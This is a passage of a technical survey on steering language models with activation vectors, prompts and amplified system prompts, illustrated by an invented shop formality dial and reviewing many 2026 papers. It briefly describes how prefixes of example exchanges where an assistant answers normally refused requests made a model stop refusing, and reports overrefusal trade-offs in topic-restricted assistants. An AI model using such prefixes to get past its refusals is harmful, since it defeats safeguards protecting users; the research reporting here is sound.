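The left side is the *log-odds* of the concept, which is 0 when the two possibilities are equally likely. The first term on the right is the prior, the model's leaning before it has read any examples. The second is the evidence from the examples. Bigelow and colleagues propose that steering shifts the prior in proportion to the steering strength, while examples add evidence. Each new example adds less than the last, so they model the evidence as the number of examples $N$ raised to a power below 1.

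In this invented example, the prior log-odds are −4, the evidence is $0.5\sqrt{N}$, and the steering vector adds 2.

| Examples in the prompt | Log-odds without steering | Probability | Log-odds with steering | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0.02 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 4 | −3 | 0.05 | −1 | 0.27 |
| 16 | −2 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 36 | −1 | 0.27 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 64 | 0 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.73 | 3 | 0.95 |

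With steering, the model reaches even odds after 16 examples instead of 64. The account also explains why behaviour can change suddenly. Moving the log-odds from −4 to −3 raises the probability by only 3 percentage points, but moving them from 0 to 1 raises it by 23. A small change in steering strength may therefore have no visible effect in one conversation and completely change the tone in another. The account also implies that a customer's text can outweigh a steering vector if it supplies enough opposing evidence.

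Bigelow and colleagues tested this on five personas, including psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism. The model read up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers that matched the persona, then answered a new question. "Yes" matched the persona on half the questions and "No" on the other half, so a general leaning towards "Yes" wouldn't count as adopting the persona. The researchers fitted their formula to the results at some steering strengths and used it to predict the results at others. On Llama-3.1-8B, the predicted and measured probabilities correlated at 0.98 on average. The researchers also tested two other models of similar size, and a task with no persona: learning scrambled labels for sentiment.

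The S-shaped curves are weak evidence for the theory. When a model chooses between "Yes" and "No", softmax converts the difference between their scores into a probability along an S-shaped curve, whatever caused the difference. The finding that the effects of steering and examples add in log-odds is more informative, because the two could have reinforced or blocked each other. An operator can use the formula to predict how much steering would replace a given number of examples. But the experiments measured short answers, not long replies, and the prompts contained examples rather than instructions such as "Reply formally".

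### States that no prompt produces

In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) argue that this account misdescribes what happens inside the model. They prove that a steered hidden state almost surely matches no state that any prompt produces.

The proof begins by counting prompts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about $10^{5000}$ prompts of up to 1,000 tokens, which is a finite number. Even if prompts could be of any length, one could still number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Hidden states are lists of real numbers, and no such numbering can cover all of those. Prompts therefore reach only isolated points in hidden-state space and miss the rest.

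A steering vector could still carry a state from one of these points to another. To rule this out, Mishra and colleagues extend an earlier proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that language models are almost surely *injective*, which means that two different prompts never produce the same hidden state. Take any two prompts, steer the model on one of them, and let

$$g(\Theta) = \lVert \tilde h - h' \rVert^2$$

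where $\tilde h$ is the steered state from one prompt, $h'$ is the ordinary state from the other, and $\Theta$ stands for the model's weights. The states match only if $g(\Theta) = 0$.

If the model's activation functions are smooth, $g$ is *real-analytic*, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, much as a curve on paper has no area. Mishra and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing one choice of weights for which $g$ is above zero, so random initial weights have probability zero of producing a match. To apply this result to trained models, they rely on an earlier result by Nikolaou and colleagues that ordinary training preserves injectivity.

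They prove this for vectors drawn at random and, separately, for differences of means. The second case needs its own proof because those vectors are computed from states that prompts produced. Suppose that prompts could produce only whole numbers as hidden states. Adding a random number such as 0.3718 would then always give a state that no prompt could produce. But the shop's engineer got her vector by subtracting one prompt-produced state from another, so it would be a whole number, and adding it could give a state that some prompt also produces. Real hidden states aren't limited to whole numbers, and the proof shows that such a match has probability zero. A last theorem shows that even if someone designs a vector to force a match at one token, the two runs almost surely differ again at the next.

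Mishra and colleagues then looked for matching prompts on three models with 0.5 to 1 billion weights. They used one vector for refusal and one for an evil persona, with ten test prompts each. Their first method, SipIt, reconstructs a prompt from its hidden states. It tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position until one produces the right state, keeps that token, and moves to the next position. SipIt recovered the original prompts from ordinary states, but with steered states it failed at the first token every time. When the researchers took the nearest token at each position instead, they mostly got the original prompt back, and that prompt produced the unsteered reply.

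SipIt considers only prompts of the original length, so the second test added a longer prefix. Mishra and colleagues placed 1 to 64 example exchanges before the test question. In each example, an assistant answered a request that the model would normally refuse. With 32 or 64 examples, the model often stopped refusing, as it did under steering, but its hidden states moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples grew. This is some evidence that the two methods work differently. However, the distance includes every change the added exchanges make to the hidden states, even changes unrelated to refusal. Comparing the states only along the refusal direction would have tested the difference more directly.

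The theorem is convincing for exact arithmetic. The proof doesn't cover the rounding that computers do, although a test on a model with weights rounded to 4 bits gave similar results. The larger problem is that an exact match between hidden states has little to do with behaviour. By the injectivity result, "Reply formally" and "Please reply formally" always produce different hidden states, but that doesn't show that they control the model in fundamentally different ways. The proof also applies to a steering vector too small to ever change a word of the output.

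Different hidden states can also give the same text. In the toy model from the section on steering vectors, every state whose first entry exceeds its second produces the word "formal" if the software takes the most likely continuation. Mishra and colleagues sometimes make the stronger claim that no real prompt produces the steered *behaviour*, but their theorem doesn't establish that. They also leave open how close a prompt can come to a steered state, which is the question that matters for the shop. All-layer PSR found steering that came close to a given prompt, which suggests that near matches exist at least in that direction.

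This also reduces the conflict with Bigelow and colleagues, whose formula predicts only the log-odds of an answer. Many hidden states can give the same log-odds, so a vector and a set of examples could have the same effect on "Yes" and "No" while leaving the model in quite different internal states. The proof does support the narrower warning that success in steering a model isn't by itself evidence that a prompt could do the same.

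### When steering one token matches a prompt

Mishra and colleagues start from a steering vector and look for a prompt, while Zhu and Zhu (2026) do the reverse in *One Token Can Be Enough*. They ask when changing one existing token can have the same effect on an attention head as adding an extra prompt token.

An attention head's output is an average of the values it reads:

$$o = \frac{\sum_j a_j v_j}{\sum_j a_j}$$

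Here $v_j$ is the value at token $j$, and $a_j$ is its attention weight before the weights are scaled to add up to 1. In an invented example, where each value is a single number for simplicity, a later token attends to the customer's question followed by an added prompt token, "formally".

| Token | Weight $a_j$ | Value $v_j$ |
|---|---|---|
| Everything before the question mark | 4 | 1 |
| "?" | 1 | 0 |
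| "formally" | 3 | 4 |

The head's output is $(4 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 0 + 3 \cdot 4)/8 = 2$. Without the prompt token it would be $4/5 = 0.8$. Steering can restore the output to 2 by making the question mark contribute as much as both tokens did together. Its weight has to become $1 + 3 = 4$ and its value has to become the weighted average of the two tokens' values, 3, which gives $(4 \cdot 1 + 4 \cdot 3)/8 = 2$.

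To do this, steering must be able to set the question mark's weight and value independently. Zhu and Zhu's condition is that there is some direction $z$ that leaves the value unchanged but alters the match between the question mark's key and the reading token's query:

$$W_V z = 0, \qquad (W_Q h)^{\top} W_K z \neq 0$$

where $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are the matrices that compute queries, keys and values, and $h$ is the hidden state of the reading token. A vector that works is

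$$r = \frac{a_p}{a_t + a_p}\,(h_p - h_t) + s z$$

where $t$ is the question mark, $p$ is the prompt token, and $h_t$ and $h_p$ are their hidden states. The first term gives the question mark the right value. The engineer can then choose the number $s$ to give it the right weight without disturbing that value.

The vector $r$ depends on the reading token, and a reply contains many tokens. Zhu and Zhu show that the same $r$ still gives an exact match for another token if the difference between its query and the original query is orthogonal to a certain one- or two-dimensional space. Otherwise, the error is at most proportional to how far the query is from meeting that condition. Longer prompts and additional steered tokens can add dimensions to this space, which makes an exact match harder to keep. In tests on OLMo 3 7B with 100 examples, the error grew with the distance from the condition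 and tended to grow with the number of tokens.

This result is compatible with the proof that steered states match no prompt, because Mishra and colleagues compare the whole hidden state at the steered token, while Zhu and Zhu compare what one head passes from it to a later token. The steered question mark can hold a state that no prompt would produce and still contribute the right amount to an average, just as 1 and 3 have the same average as 2 and 2.

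Zhu and Zhu's match also covers only one head in one layer, with the other hidden states held fixed, whereas a real prompt token acts through all the heads in every layer. A single vector may not produce this match in several heads at once, and they don't claim that steering can reproduce a prompt's effect on a whole model.

### Steering that stops after one token

A prompt enters once and still influences the end of a long reply. Zhu and Zhu tested whether steering could do the same. *Prefix Steering* adds an ordinary difference-of-means vector at the last token of the prompt, and sometimes at the first few tokens of the reply, then stops.

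A shorter intervention may need to be stronger. If full steering adds $\lambda r$ at a set of tokens $S$, then the strength at a single token $j$ that best imitates it is approximately

$$\beta^* = \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i \in S} a_i}{a_j}$$

Suppose the software steers five tokens at strength 0.1, their attention weights add up to 6, and the last prompt token accounts for 2 of that. Matching the effect by steering only the last token would take a strength of 0.1 × 6/2 = 0.3. Of the strengths Zhu and Zhu tested against steering 128 tokens, the one given by this formula had the smallest average error in the attention output. It may not give the best replies, because matching full steering exactly would also reproduce its side effects.

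The main experiment tested Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 14 billion weights and OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion. Zhu and Zhu made each of the vectors for safety, sentiment and politeness from 100 positive and 100 negative examples. For the two formatting tasks, they used 50 mathematics problems with and without the instruction.

| Task | What counts as control | What counts as preserved ability |
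|---|---|---|
| Safety | Refusing or safely answering harmful requests | Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning |
| Sentiment | A clearly positive reply | MMLU-Pro accuracy |
| Politeness | A courteous reply | MMLU-Pro accuracy |
| Boxed answer | A final line with the answer in a LaTeX box | Accuracy on 400 MATH-500 problems |
| Plain answer | A final line with the answer in plain text | Accuracy on the same problems |

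Zhu and Zhu used 50 separate examples per task to choose the layer and strength that gave the most control while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered model's accuracy. They then compared steering at one token, at five tokens and throughout the reply. Steering at one or five tokens often kept much of the control of full steering and reduced accuracy less. Five tokens generally gave more control than one but reduced accuracy more. Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering gave stronger control on safety and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models already tend to box their answers, so an instruction to use plain text has to override that tendency.

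The formatting tasks are the most striking, because the model may write up to 4,096 tokens and the judge checks the final line. In the safety task, by contrast, steering one token can make the model begin with "Sorry", which then makes a refusal likely. The effect of early steering could last until the end of a long solution in two ways. The steered token's altered keys and values stay in memory, where later tokens can attend to them, or the first words of the reply may influence the rest. The experiments don't separate these explanations, but a test could do so by restoring the original keys and values after the first few words and leaving those words in place.

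The advantage over full steering may be smaller than it looks. Zhu and Zhu tried only four strengths for additive steering, each ten times the one before. Full steering acts at every token and may need a strength between two of those, in which case the tested strengths would make it look either too weak or too destructive. On OLMo 3 7B, they also tested schedules that reduce the strength gradually or adapt it to the text. These sometimes gave more control than a short prefix, but didn't consistently improve both control and accuracy.

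The shop could easily try a prefix, since its engineer already has the formality vector that a prefix needs. Formality has to last through the whole reply, as politeness does. These tests covered only single replies, so they don't show whether one push would last through a long conversation.

### A strength dial for a written prompt

The shop may want to keep its instruction in words and still be able to turn it up. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, offer a dial for this, which they call *system prompt strength*. At each token, software runs the model twice, once with the shop's system prompt and once with a default such as "You are a helpful assistant". It then exaggerates the difference between the two sets of scores:

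$$p_\alpha = \text{softmax}\big(z^{\text{sys}} + \alpha\,(z^{\text{sys}} - z^{\text{def}})\big)$$

Here $z^{\text{sys}}$ and $z^{\text{def}}$ are the scores for every possible next token under the two prompts. At $\alpha = 0$ the shop's prompt has its ordinary effect. (This $\alpha$ multiplies a difference in output scores, where a steering strength multiplies a vector in hidden-state space.)

Suppose the model has again written "Your parcel", and only "is" and "'s" can follow. The scores are invented.

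| | Score of "is" | Score of "'s" | Probability of "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.12 |
| "Reply formally", $\alpha = 0$ | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.38 |
| "Reply formally", $\alpha = 1$ | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.73 |
| "Reply formally", $\alpha = 2$ | 4.0 | 1.5 | 0.92 |

The instruction made formal language more likely, but not by enough to change the most likely word. That word does change at $\alpha = 1$. The log-odds of "is" rise by 1.5 for each unit of $\alpha$, much as log-odds rise with steering strength in Bigelow and colleagues' account.

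This control lies between a prompt and an internal signal. Its meaning is set by text that anyone can read and the model can quote, but its strength is set by a number outside that text. Like most steering, it acts at every token. It needs the output scores but not the hidden states, and it roughly doubles the computation.

Dong and colleagues tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion weights. At $\alpha = 1$, strict accuracy on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval rose for all five, by 8.5 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B and by 1.1 to 2.5 for the others. Dong and colleagues report an average gain of 5.2 points, but their results for the five models average 3.1. At $\alpha = 2$, four of the five did worse than with no amplification.

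The dial also made accuracy depend less on how the instructions were worded. Across five phrasings of the same instructions, Qwen-2.5-7B's strict accuracy ranged from 56.8% to 63.8% at $\alpha = 0$ and from 65.0% to 68.6% at $\alpha = 1$.

Higher settings of $\alpha$ helped the model follow instructions that conflict with its training as a helpful assistant. When Dong and colleagues told Qwen-2.5-14B to act as a student who is weak at mathematics, it still solved 91% of the problems at $\alpha = 0$, but only 31.5% at $\alpha = 1$ and 11% at $\alpha = 2$. The same settings lowered its accuracy in the role of a strong student, from 92.5% at $\alpha = 0$ to 90% at $\alpha = 1$ and 75.5% at $\alpha = 2$.

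A shop that wants its assistant to discuss only furniture would face a similar trade-off. On a test of assistants restricted to one subject, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 2 increased the share of ordinary off-topic questions that Llama-3.1-8B refused from 18% to 81%, but reduced the share of legitimate questions it accepted from 99% to 44%. The contrast with the default prompt strengthened refusal in general along with the intended restriction.

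A better-chosen contrast largely fixed this for Llama. Dong and colleagues replaced the default with a prompt describing the unwanted behaviour, an assistant that answers everything regardless of its role. At $\alpha = 3$, Llama then refused 63% of off-topic questions and still accepted 96% of legitimate ones. But it refused only 5% of off-topic questions written to trick it, compared with 30% under the cruder contrast at $\alpha = 2$. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the new contrast raised acceptance of legitimate questions from 53% to 78% but lowered refusal of ordinary off-topic ones from 66% to 53%, so a shop that wanted a stricter assistant would have got a more lenient one.

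## How far and how reliably a model can be controlled

A shop that sets its formality dial to 7 assumes that the model can write a reply that formal, that it can do so whatever the customer has said, and that a setting of 7 produces a formality of 7. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) turns these assumptions into definitions that a program can test. The toolkit, which Apple released, uses ideas from control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots.

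### Reachable, controllable and calibrated

A conversation begins from a starting point $x_0$, such as a customer's first message. At each turn somebody supplies a control input $u$ from a permitted set $\mathcal{U}$, the model replies, and a scoring program turns the reply into a measurement $y$, for example a formality score from 0 to 1. The *reachable set* contains every measurement that some choice of inputs can produce at turn $t$:

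$$R(x_0, \mathcal{U}, t) = \{\, y : \text{some } u_0, \dots, u_{t-1} \in \mathcal{U} \text{ give } y_t = y \,\}$$

A model is *controllable* on a set of measurements if it can reach all of them from every starting point. *Calibration* is how closely the measurement follows the request. Cheng and colleagues measure calibration by the correlation between request and measurement, and by the average size of the error.

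A model can have one property without the other. In this invented example, the shop's dial has three positions:

| Dial position | Formality of reply to a chatty customer | Formality of reply to a stiff complaint |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 5 |
| 5 | 2 | 8 |
| 8 | 5 | 2 |

The model is controllable on {2, 5, 8} because each customer can get all three kinds of reply, but the dial is useless to anyone who relies on its numbers. Conversely, when Cheng and colleagues asked SmolLM3-3B for odd or even numbers, it usually gave the right kind but failed their test of controllability because its success depended on the starting point.

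### How many samples a test needs

Nobody can try every input from every starting point, so the toolkit samples them. It first divides the measurements into $N$ bins. For example, formality scores from 0 to 1 with a tolerance of 0.1 give 10 bins.

For one starting point, the software draws inputs at random and records which bins the replies fall into. It ignores bins that come up with a probability below some small threshold $p$. If a bin has probability $p$ or more, then $m$ samples all miss it with probability at most $(1-p)^m$. The chance of missing at least one of $N$ such bins is at most $N(1-p)^m$. Keeping this below a limit $\delta_R$ requires

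$$m \ge \max\left(N,\; \frac{\log(\delta_R / N)}{\log(1-p)}\right)$$

The software repeats this from $k$ starting points and keeps only the bins that it reached from all of them. Sampling can't prove that a bin is reachable from literally every starting point, so the definition allows some exceptions: a bin qualifies if at least a share $1-\alpha$ of starting points can reach it. (This $\alpha$ is a tolerance and has nothing to do with steering strength.) A bin that doesn't qualify passes $k$ checks with probability less than $(1-\alpha)^k$, which leads to the second bound:

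$$k \ge \frac{\log(\varepsilon\, \delta_C)}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the limit on the total weight of wrongly kept bins, and $\delta_C$ is the accepted chance of exceeding it. A bin weighs more if more starting points can reach it. The full result holds with probability at least $(1-\delta_C)(1-\delta_R)^k$.

Suppose the shop tests its dial with 10 bins, $p = 0.05$, $\delta_R = 0.001$, $\alpha = 0.1$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta_C = 0.05$.

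| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per starting point, $m$ | log(0.0001) / log(0.95) = 179.6 | 180 |
| Starting points, $k$ | log(0.005) / log(0.9) = 50.3 | 51 |
| Samples in all | 180 × 51 | 9,180 |
| Confidence | 0.95 × 0.999⁵¹ | about 90% |

The tolerance $\alpha$ has a large effect on the number of starting points needed. If the shop wanted 99% of customers, instead of 90%, to be able to get every level of formality, it would need 528 starting points.

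These bounds hold for any model because they use no information about how it works. When the first bound was checked on Gemma3-4B, the formula gave 104 samples, but about 40 were enough. The guarantee applies only to the inputs, starting points and scoring program that the tester chose. If the shop tests with polite questions and its customers send angry ones, it learns little from the result. The procedure can also overcount the bins a model reaches. With 180 samples, a reply that comes up only 3% of the time will almost certainly appear, so its bin can count as reached even though it is below the 5% threshold. The proof of the second bound treats the sampled sets as accurate, so it doesn't account for these extra bins.

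### The formality test

Cheng and colleagues asked three small models to write a story with a given formality, drawn at random from 0 to 100%. A classifier scored the result. If the score was wrong, they told the model in the next message whether its story was too formal or too informal, and gave the requested and actual scores. Each conversation ran for up to five turns. The tolerance $\alpha$ was 0.1 and the overall confidence was 95%.

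Without examples, none of the three models was fully controllable within five turns, and all of them leaned towards formal text. When the first request included five example stories with their scores, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B became fully controllable by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not. One turn with examples covered more of the range than five turns of feedback without them for Qwen and Gemma, but less for SmolLM3.

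The models often overshot. Feedback worked well in one conversation with Qwen3-4B, where the target was 25.65% formality and the score rose from 12.27% on the first attempt to 25.24% on the second. In another conversation, the target was 96.31% and the first attempt scored 99.72%. After four rounds of feedback that the text was too formal, the score was still above 99.6%. The model kept rewriting one sentence about proceeding to a designated location, changing "at once" to "immediately", then to "without delay", and then back. A feedback controller calculates the size of its correction, but here the model had to infer from verbal feedback how much less formal to be.

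Calibration also varied, with Qwen3-4B's typical error at about 9 percentage points when it was given examples, within the tolerance of 10. Without examples, even a Qwen model with 14 billion weights was off by about 25 points on average, compared with the 33 expected from replies of random formality. Controllability improved with size from 0.6 to 14 billion weights, but calibration improved mostly among the smaller models.

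A good result on one task didn't carry over to others. Gemma3-4B was fully controllable on formality but not on producing odd and even numbers, which Qwen3-4B did perfectly. When asked for a sentence with a given average word length, Qwen3-4B covered only 7% of the range and tended to produce stock sentences such as the one about the quick brown fox.

All of these tests used prompts. The definitions also apply to a steering vector, with a range of steering strengths as the permitted inputs, but Cheng and colleagues didn't test one. The best evidence on how internal signals compare with prompts comes from benchmarks, which measure average performance and provide no guarantee.

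### What AxBench measured, and later results

*AxBench* gives every method the same task: answer an ordinary instruction, such as a request for a poem, while working in a given concept, such as baseball. A judge model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept ($c$), how well it follows the instruction ($i$) and how fluent it is ($f$). The score is the harmonic mean:

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

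Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but ratings of 2, 2 and 0 give 0. A steered model that writes "baseball baseball baseball" therefore scores 0, however strongly it expresses the concept.

In the 2025 results, where sparse autoencoders did badly, prompting also did much better than fine-tuning with *LoRA*, which trains a small set of extra weights. The prompts were fairly elaborate because another language model wrote one for each concept. When *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) rebuilt this baseline, the prompts averaged 93 tokens, and Gemma-2-9B scored 1.079 with them.

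Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that *AxBench* underestimated how well sparse autoencoders can steer a model. They labelled features using user-tagged posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A feature that was active on posts tagged "baseball" and on few others got that label. They kept only features that scored well on a measure meant to predict steering ability, and they chose a separate strength for each feature, whereas *AxBench* had used one strength for all. With these changes, sparse autoencoders steered almost as well as LoRA but still not as well as prompting.

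This shows that some autoencoder features are good controls, but an operator needs a control for a particular attribute. The pipeline keeps the 50 best matches between a feature and a label, whatever the labels are, so a shop that wants to adjust formality might find that formality isn't among them. Jørgensen and Hansen also suggest that the comparison with prompting can seem unfair, because developers train these models to follow instructions. That matters when judging how well a method finds concepts inside a model, but not to a shop that only wants formal replies.

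Methods that train an intervention for each concept have done better. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), a trained "shift adapter" scored 0.867 on 500 *AxBench* concepts with Gemma-2-2B, against 0.914 for LoRA. That test used different instructions and replies half as long, so its scores aren't comparable with the published ranking. Heyman and Vandeputte's trained replacements for prompts beat prompting on two subsets. The large gap in the 2025 results is therefore partly due to comparing prompts with directions found using little compute.

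### Broad aims and exact words

*AxBench* took its concepts from descriptions of autoencoder features, so it mixes broad concepts with very specific ones. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) separates broad concepts from specific ones. Its benchmark, SteerEval, covers personality, sentiment and features of language, each at three levels of detail. At the first level, the model must express a general aim, such as autonomy. At the second, it must do so in a certain way, such as by presenting decisions as its own choices. At the third, it must use a particular expression, such as "self-authored".

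The researchers tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on eight concepts for each combination of domain and level. A judge model gave three ratings from 0 to 4, and the score is their harmonic mean. The table shows scores averaged over the three models and three domains.

| Method | General aim | Manner | Exact expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.07 |
| Prompt | 2.85 | 3.06 | 2.98 |
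| Prompt with three examples | 3.14 | 3.36 | 3.20 |
| Vector from principal components | 1.68 | 1.49 | 0.09 |
| Difference of means | 2.79 | 2.80 | 0.13 |
| Trained vector (RePS) | 2.89 | 2.75 | 1.31 |

Prompting led overall, but the two better vector methods came close to a plain prompt on general aims, the first level. On Gemma-2-9B, the trained vector scored 3.02 there, the same as a prompt with examples. The vectors' average scores dropped sharply only at the third level, although Xu and colleagues describe steering as falling well behind at both of the more detailed levels. At the second level, the vectors scored about the same as at the first, while prompting improved. On Gemma, the trained vector beat prompting on personality at the second level, 3.48 to 3.27.

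The collapse at the third level may happen because a reply that must contain "self-authored" needs a strong push at one moment and none afterwards, which a fixed vector can't give. Increasing the steering strength tended to raise the concept rating up to a point, but eventually the replies ignored the question or became less fluent. For exact expressions, the concept rating often stayed low even at those strengths.

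The shop's dial controls formality, which is a general aim, so this is the kind of task where a vector can compete with a prompt. If the shop also wants every reply to end with its returns policy, it would do better to use a prompt or have its software paste the text in. A language model judged the replies in the benchmark. The benchmark covers only single replies and one concept at a time, so it doesn't show how well a dial works over a long conversation.

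### Behaviours that resist a steering vector

A good average can hide many failures. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested contrastive activation addition on 36 datasets of two-option questions about a model's personality and attitudes. They used Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023, and measured how strongly it preferred the answer that showed the behaviour:

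$$m = \text{score}(\text{matching answer}) - \text{score}(\text{other answer})$$

Steering should raise $m$, and on average it did, but it lowered $m$ for about a third of all questions. The share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset. A lower $m$ doesn't always change the answer. If "Yes" leads "No" by 1 before steering and by 0.4 afterwards, the model still answers "Yes". But a control that pushed a third of replies the wrong way, even slightly, would be a poor one.

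How well steering worked depended much more on the behaviour being steered than on the wording of the training prompts. Braun and colleagues compared seven ways of building the prompts used to produce the steering vectors. The resulting vectors worked about equally well, even though they often pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07 (where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle).

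Two properties of the training examples predicted which behaviours steering would work on. One was *directional agreement*, which measures whether the difference between the two hidden states in each pair points the same way as the average difference. Here are two invented sets of four pairs, in which each hidden state has only two numbers.

| Set | Differences, formal minus casual | Average | Mean cosine with the average |
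|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0), (2, 1), (2, −1), (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 0.95 |
| B | (5, 0), (1, 4), (1, −4), (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 0.62 |

Both sets give the same steering vector, which suits every pair in set A. In set B, two pairs differ mostly in the second number, and in opposite directions, so for those customers the vector has little to do with what makes a reply formal. The other predictor was *separability*. Steering worked better where the hidden states with and without the behaviour formed two distinct clusters along the steering direction.

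Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to 38 datasets and six newer models with 3 to 14 billion weights. They measured steerability as *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) had done: plot the average $m$ against the steering strength, fit a straight line and take its slope. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

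$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert^2}{\text{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \text{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the difference-of-means vector. The traces in the denominator are the total variances of the positive and negative groups, each summed over every entry. If the averages are 2 apart and each group has a total variance of 1, the ratio is $4/2 = 2$. If each group has a total variance of 10, the ratio is $4/20 = 0.2$, and the same gap is hard to detect.

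Across all models and datasets, SNR correlated with steerability at $r = 0.76$, which accounts for a little over half of the variation. The correlation barely changed when Bhattarai and Alhanai controlled for the dataset or the layer. Part of it may result from the length of the steering vector. If the vector keeps its original length, a wider gap between the averages also means a stronger push at each strength, and so a steeper line. But directional agreement, which doesn't depend on the length of the average difference, predicted steerability nearly as well.

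The shop's engineer can calculate both numbers from her 400 prompts before she steers any replies. They would help her decide whether formality is worth trying and which layer to use. She couldn't use them to predict which customers' messages the steering will go wrong on, because steerability here is an average over a whole dataset. The studies also measured only the preference between two given answers, so a vector with a high SNR could still make free-form replies less fluent.

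### No direction, or a bad estimate of one

It is less clear why these numbers predict success. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis on the same 36 datasets, argues that the method fails on some behaviours because the model represents them non-linearly, so no single direction can capture them. If that is right, more or better examples won't help, and the shop needs a method that can do more than add a fixed vector.

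Bhattarai and Alhanai offer evidence that SNR can also be low because the estimate from the examples misses a good direction that does exist. They built artificial hidden states in which the behaviour had a true direction, mixed with other features, and estimated that direction from examples in the usual way. SNR closely tracked how near the estimate came to the true direction, with a rank correlation of 0.91. When a poor estimate is the problem, the solution is better examples. Ye and colleagues' experiments on the source of steering vectors fit this account, since changing only what they subtracted tripled the success rate on one model.

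One explanation can hold for some behaviours and the other for others, and neither SNR nor directional agreement distinguishes between them. A more direct test would be to train a single vector by gradient descent on a behaviour where the difference of means fails. If the trained vector works, a usable direction existed and the difference of means failed to find it.

A steering vector that works might not be what the model itself uses to represent the behaviour. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla used a sparse autoencoder to break down steering vectors for 950 concepts on Gemma-2-2B into features. If the vector for baseball encodes baseball, the autoencoder's baseball feature should be prominent in it. The matching feature was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. This doesn't prove that the vectors encode something else, because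 the autoencoder's features may be a poor guide to what the model represents. But it does mean that an engineer can't infer from a vector's success at one strength what the vector represents or what it will do at another strength.

### One vector, four strengths, four tasks

An experiment from November 2026 shows how badly that inference can fail. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector $v$ together with four strengths. Adding $\alpha_1 v$ to the hidden states steers the model towards one task, such as writing with negative sentiment. Adding $\alpha_2 v$, $\alpha_3 v$ or $\alpha_4 v$ steers it towards three different tasks, and each strength affects only its own task. (Here $\alpha$ is again the steering strength.)

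This contradicts the assumption behind a dial, which is that the direction determines what changes and the strength determines how much. The layers after the steered one aren't linear, so they can respond to a certain range of values instead of to more and more. Let $x$ be the component of the hidden state along $v$. Three neurons that each pass on only positive values can together compute

$$f(x) = \max(0, x-2) - 2\max(0, x-3) + \max(0, x-4)$$

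The function $f$ is 0 at $x = 1$, rises to 1 at $x = 3$, and returns to 0 at $x = 5$. If $f$ switched on sad language, steering at a strength of 3 would make the text gloomy, but steering at 5 would not. A similar group of neurons tuned to values around 5 could switch on something unrelated. This is one possible explanation for the result, and a real model may work differently.

Hewitt's vector is unusual because he deliberately used gradient descent to find one whose meaning changes with strength, whereas the shop's engineer only subtracted two averages. The experiment doesn't show how often ordinary vectors change meaning in this way. Other evidence suggests that, over some range, increasing the strength of many vectors produces more of the same effect. Bigelow and colleagues could predict the effect of steering at strengths they had left out of their fit, and Xu and colleagues found that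 concept ratings mostly rose with strength until the text deteriorated.

Hewitt anticipates the objection that his vectors are unnatural. He sees no reason to call an average of hidden states more natural than a trained vector, and he points out that trained vectors steer better. He argues that anyone who believes ordinary vectors are safe from this effect should define what makes them natural and show that the definition excludes his examples. That is a fair demand of a theory about how models represent concepts, but the shop only has to know that its own vector does the same thing at every strength it offers.

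The shop has to test its dial along the whole scale. If 3 gives relaxed replies and 9 gives stiff ones, 6 will probably fall in between, but somebody has to read replies at 6 to know. The software should also refuse strengths outside the tested range. A controller that picks the strength for each message needs the same limits.

Combining dials is even riskier. In a second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steer well towards their own task, but whose sum steers towards a third, unrelated task. This doesn't have to happen in practice, since Beaglehole and colleagues combined several ordinary vectors successfully. But if the shop adds an 11-position brevity dial to its 11-position formality dial, customers can choose from 121 combinations, and testing each dial separately covers only 21 of them.

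## Controls offered to users and operators

Once the furniture shop's engineer has a formality vector and knows which strengths work, she still has to turn them into a control that the shop's manager can use. The control needs a name that means the same thing to the manager as it does in practice, and a rule that converts each position into a signal. On the shop's dial from 0 to 10, position 5 could stand for the ordinary assistant:

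$$\alpha = \frac{d - 5}{5}\,\alpha_{\max}$$

Here $d$ is the dial position and $\alpha_{\max}$ is the largest strength at which test replies stayed readable. If $\alpha_{\max}$ is 8, position 7 gives a strength of 3.2, and no position gives a strength above 8. A sample reply next to the dial would show the manager the effect before a customer sees it. Returning the dial to 5 sets $\alpha$ to zero, which restores the original assistant exactly.

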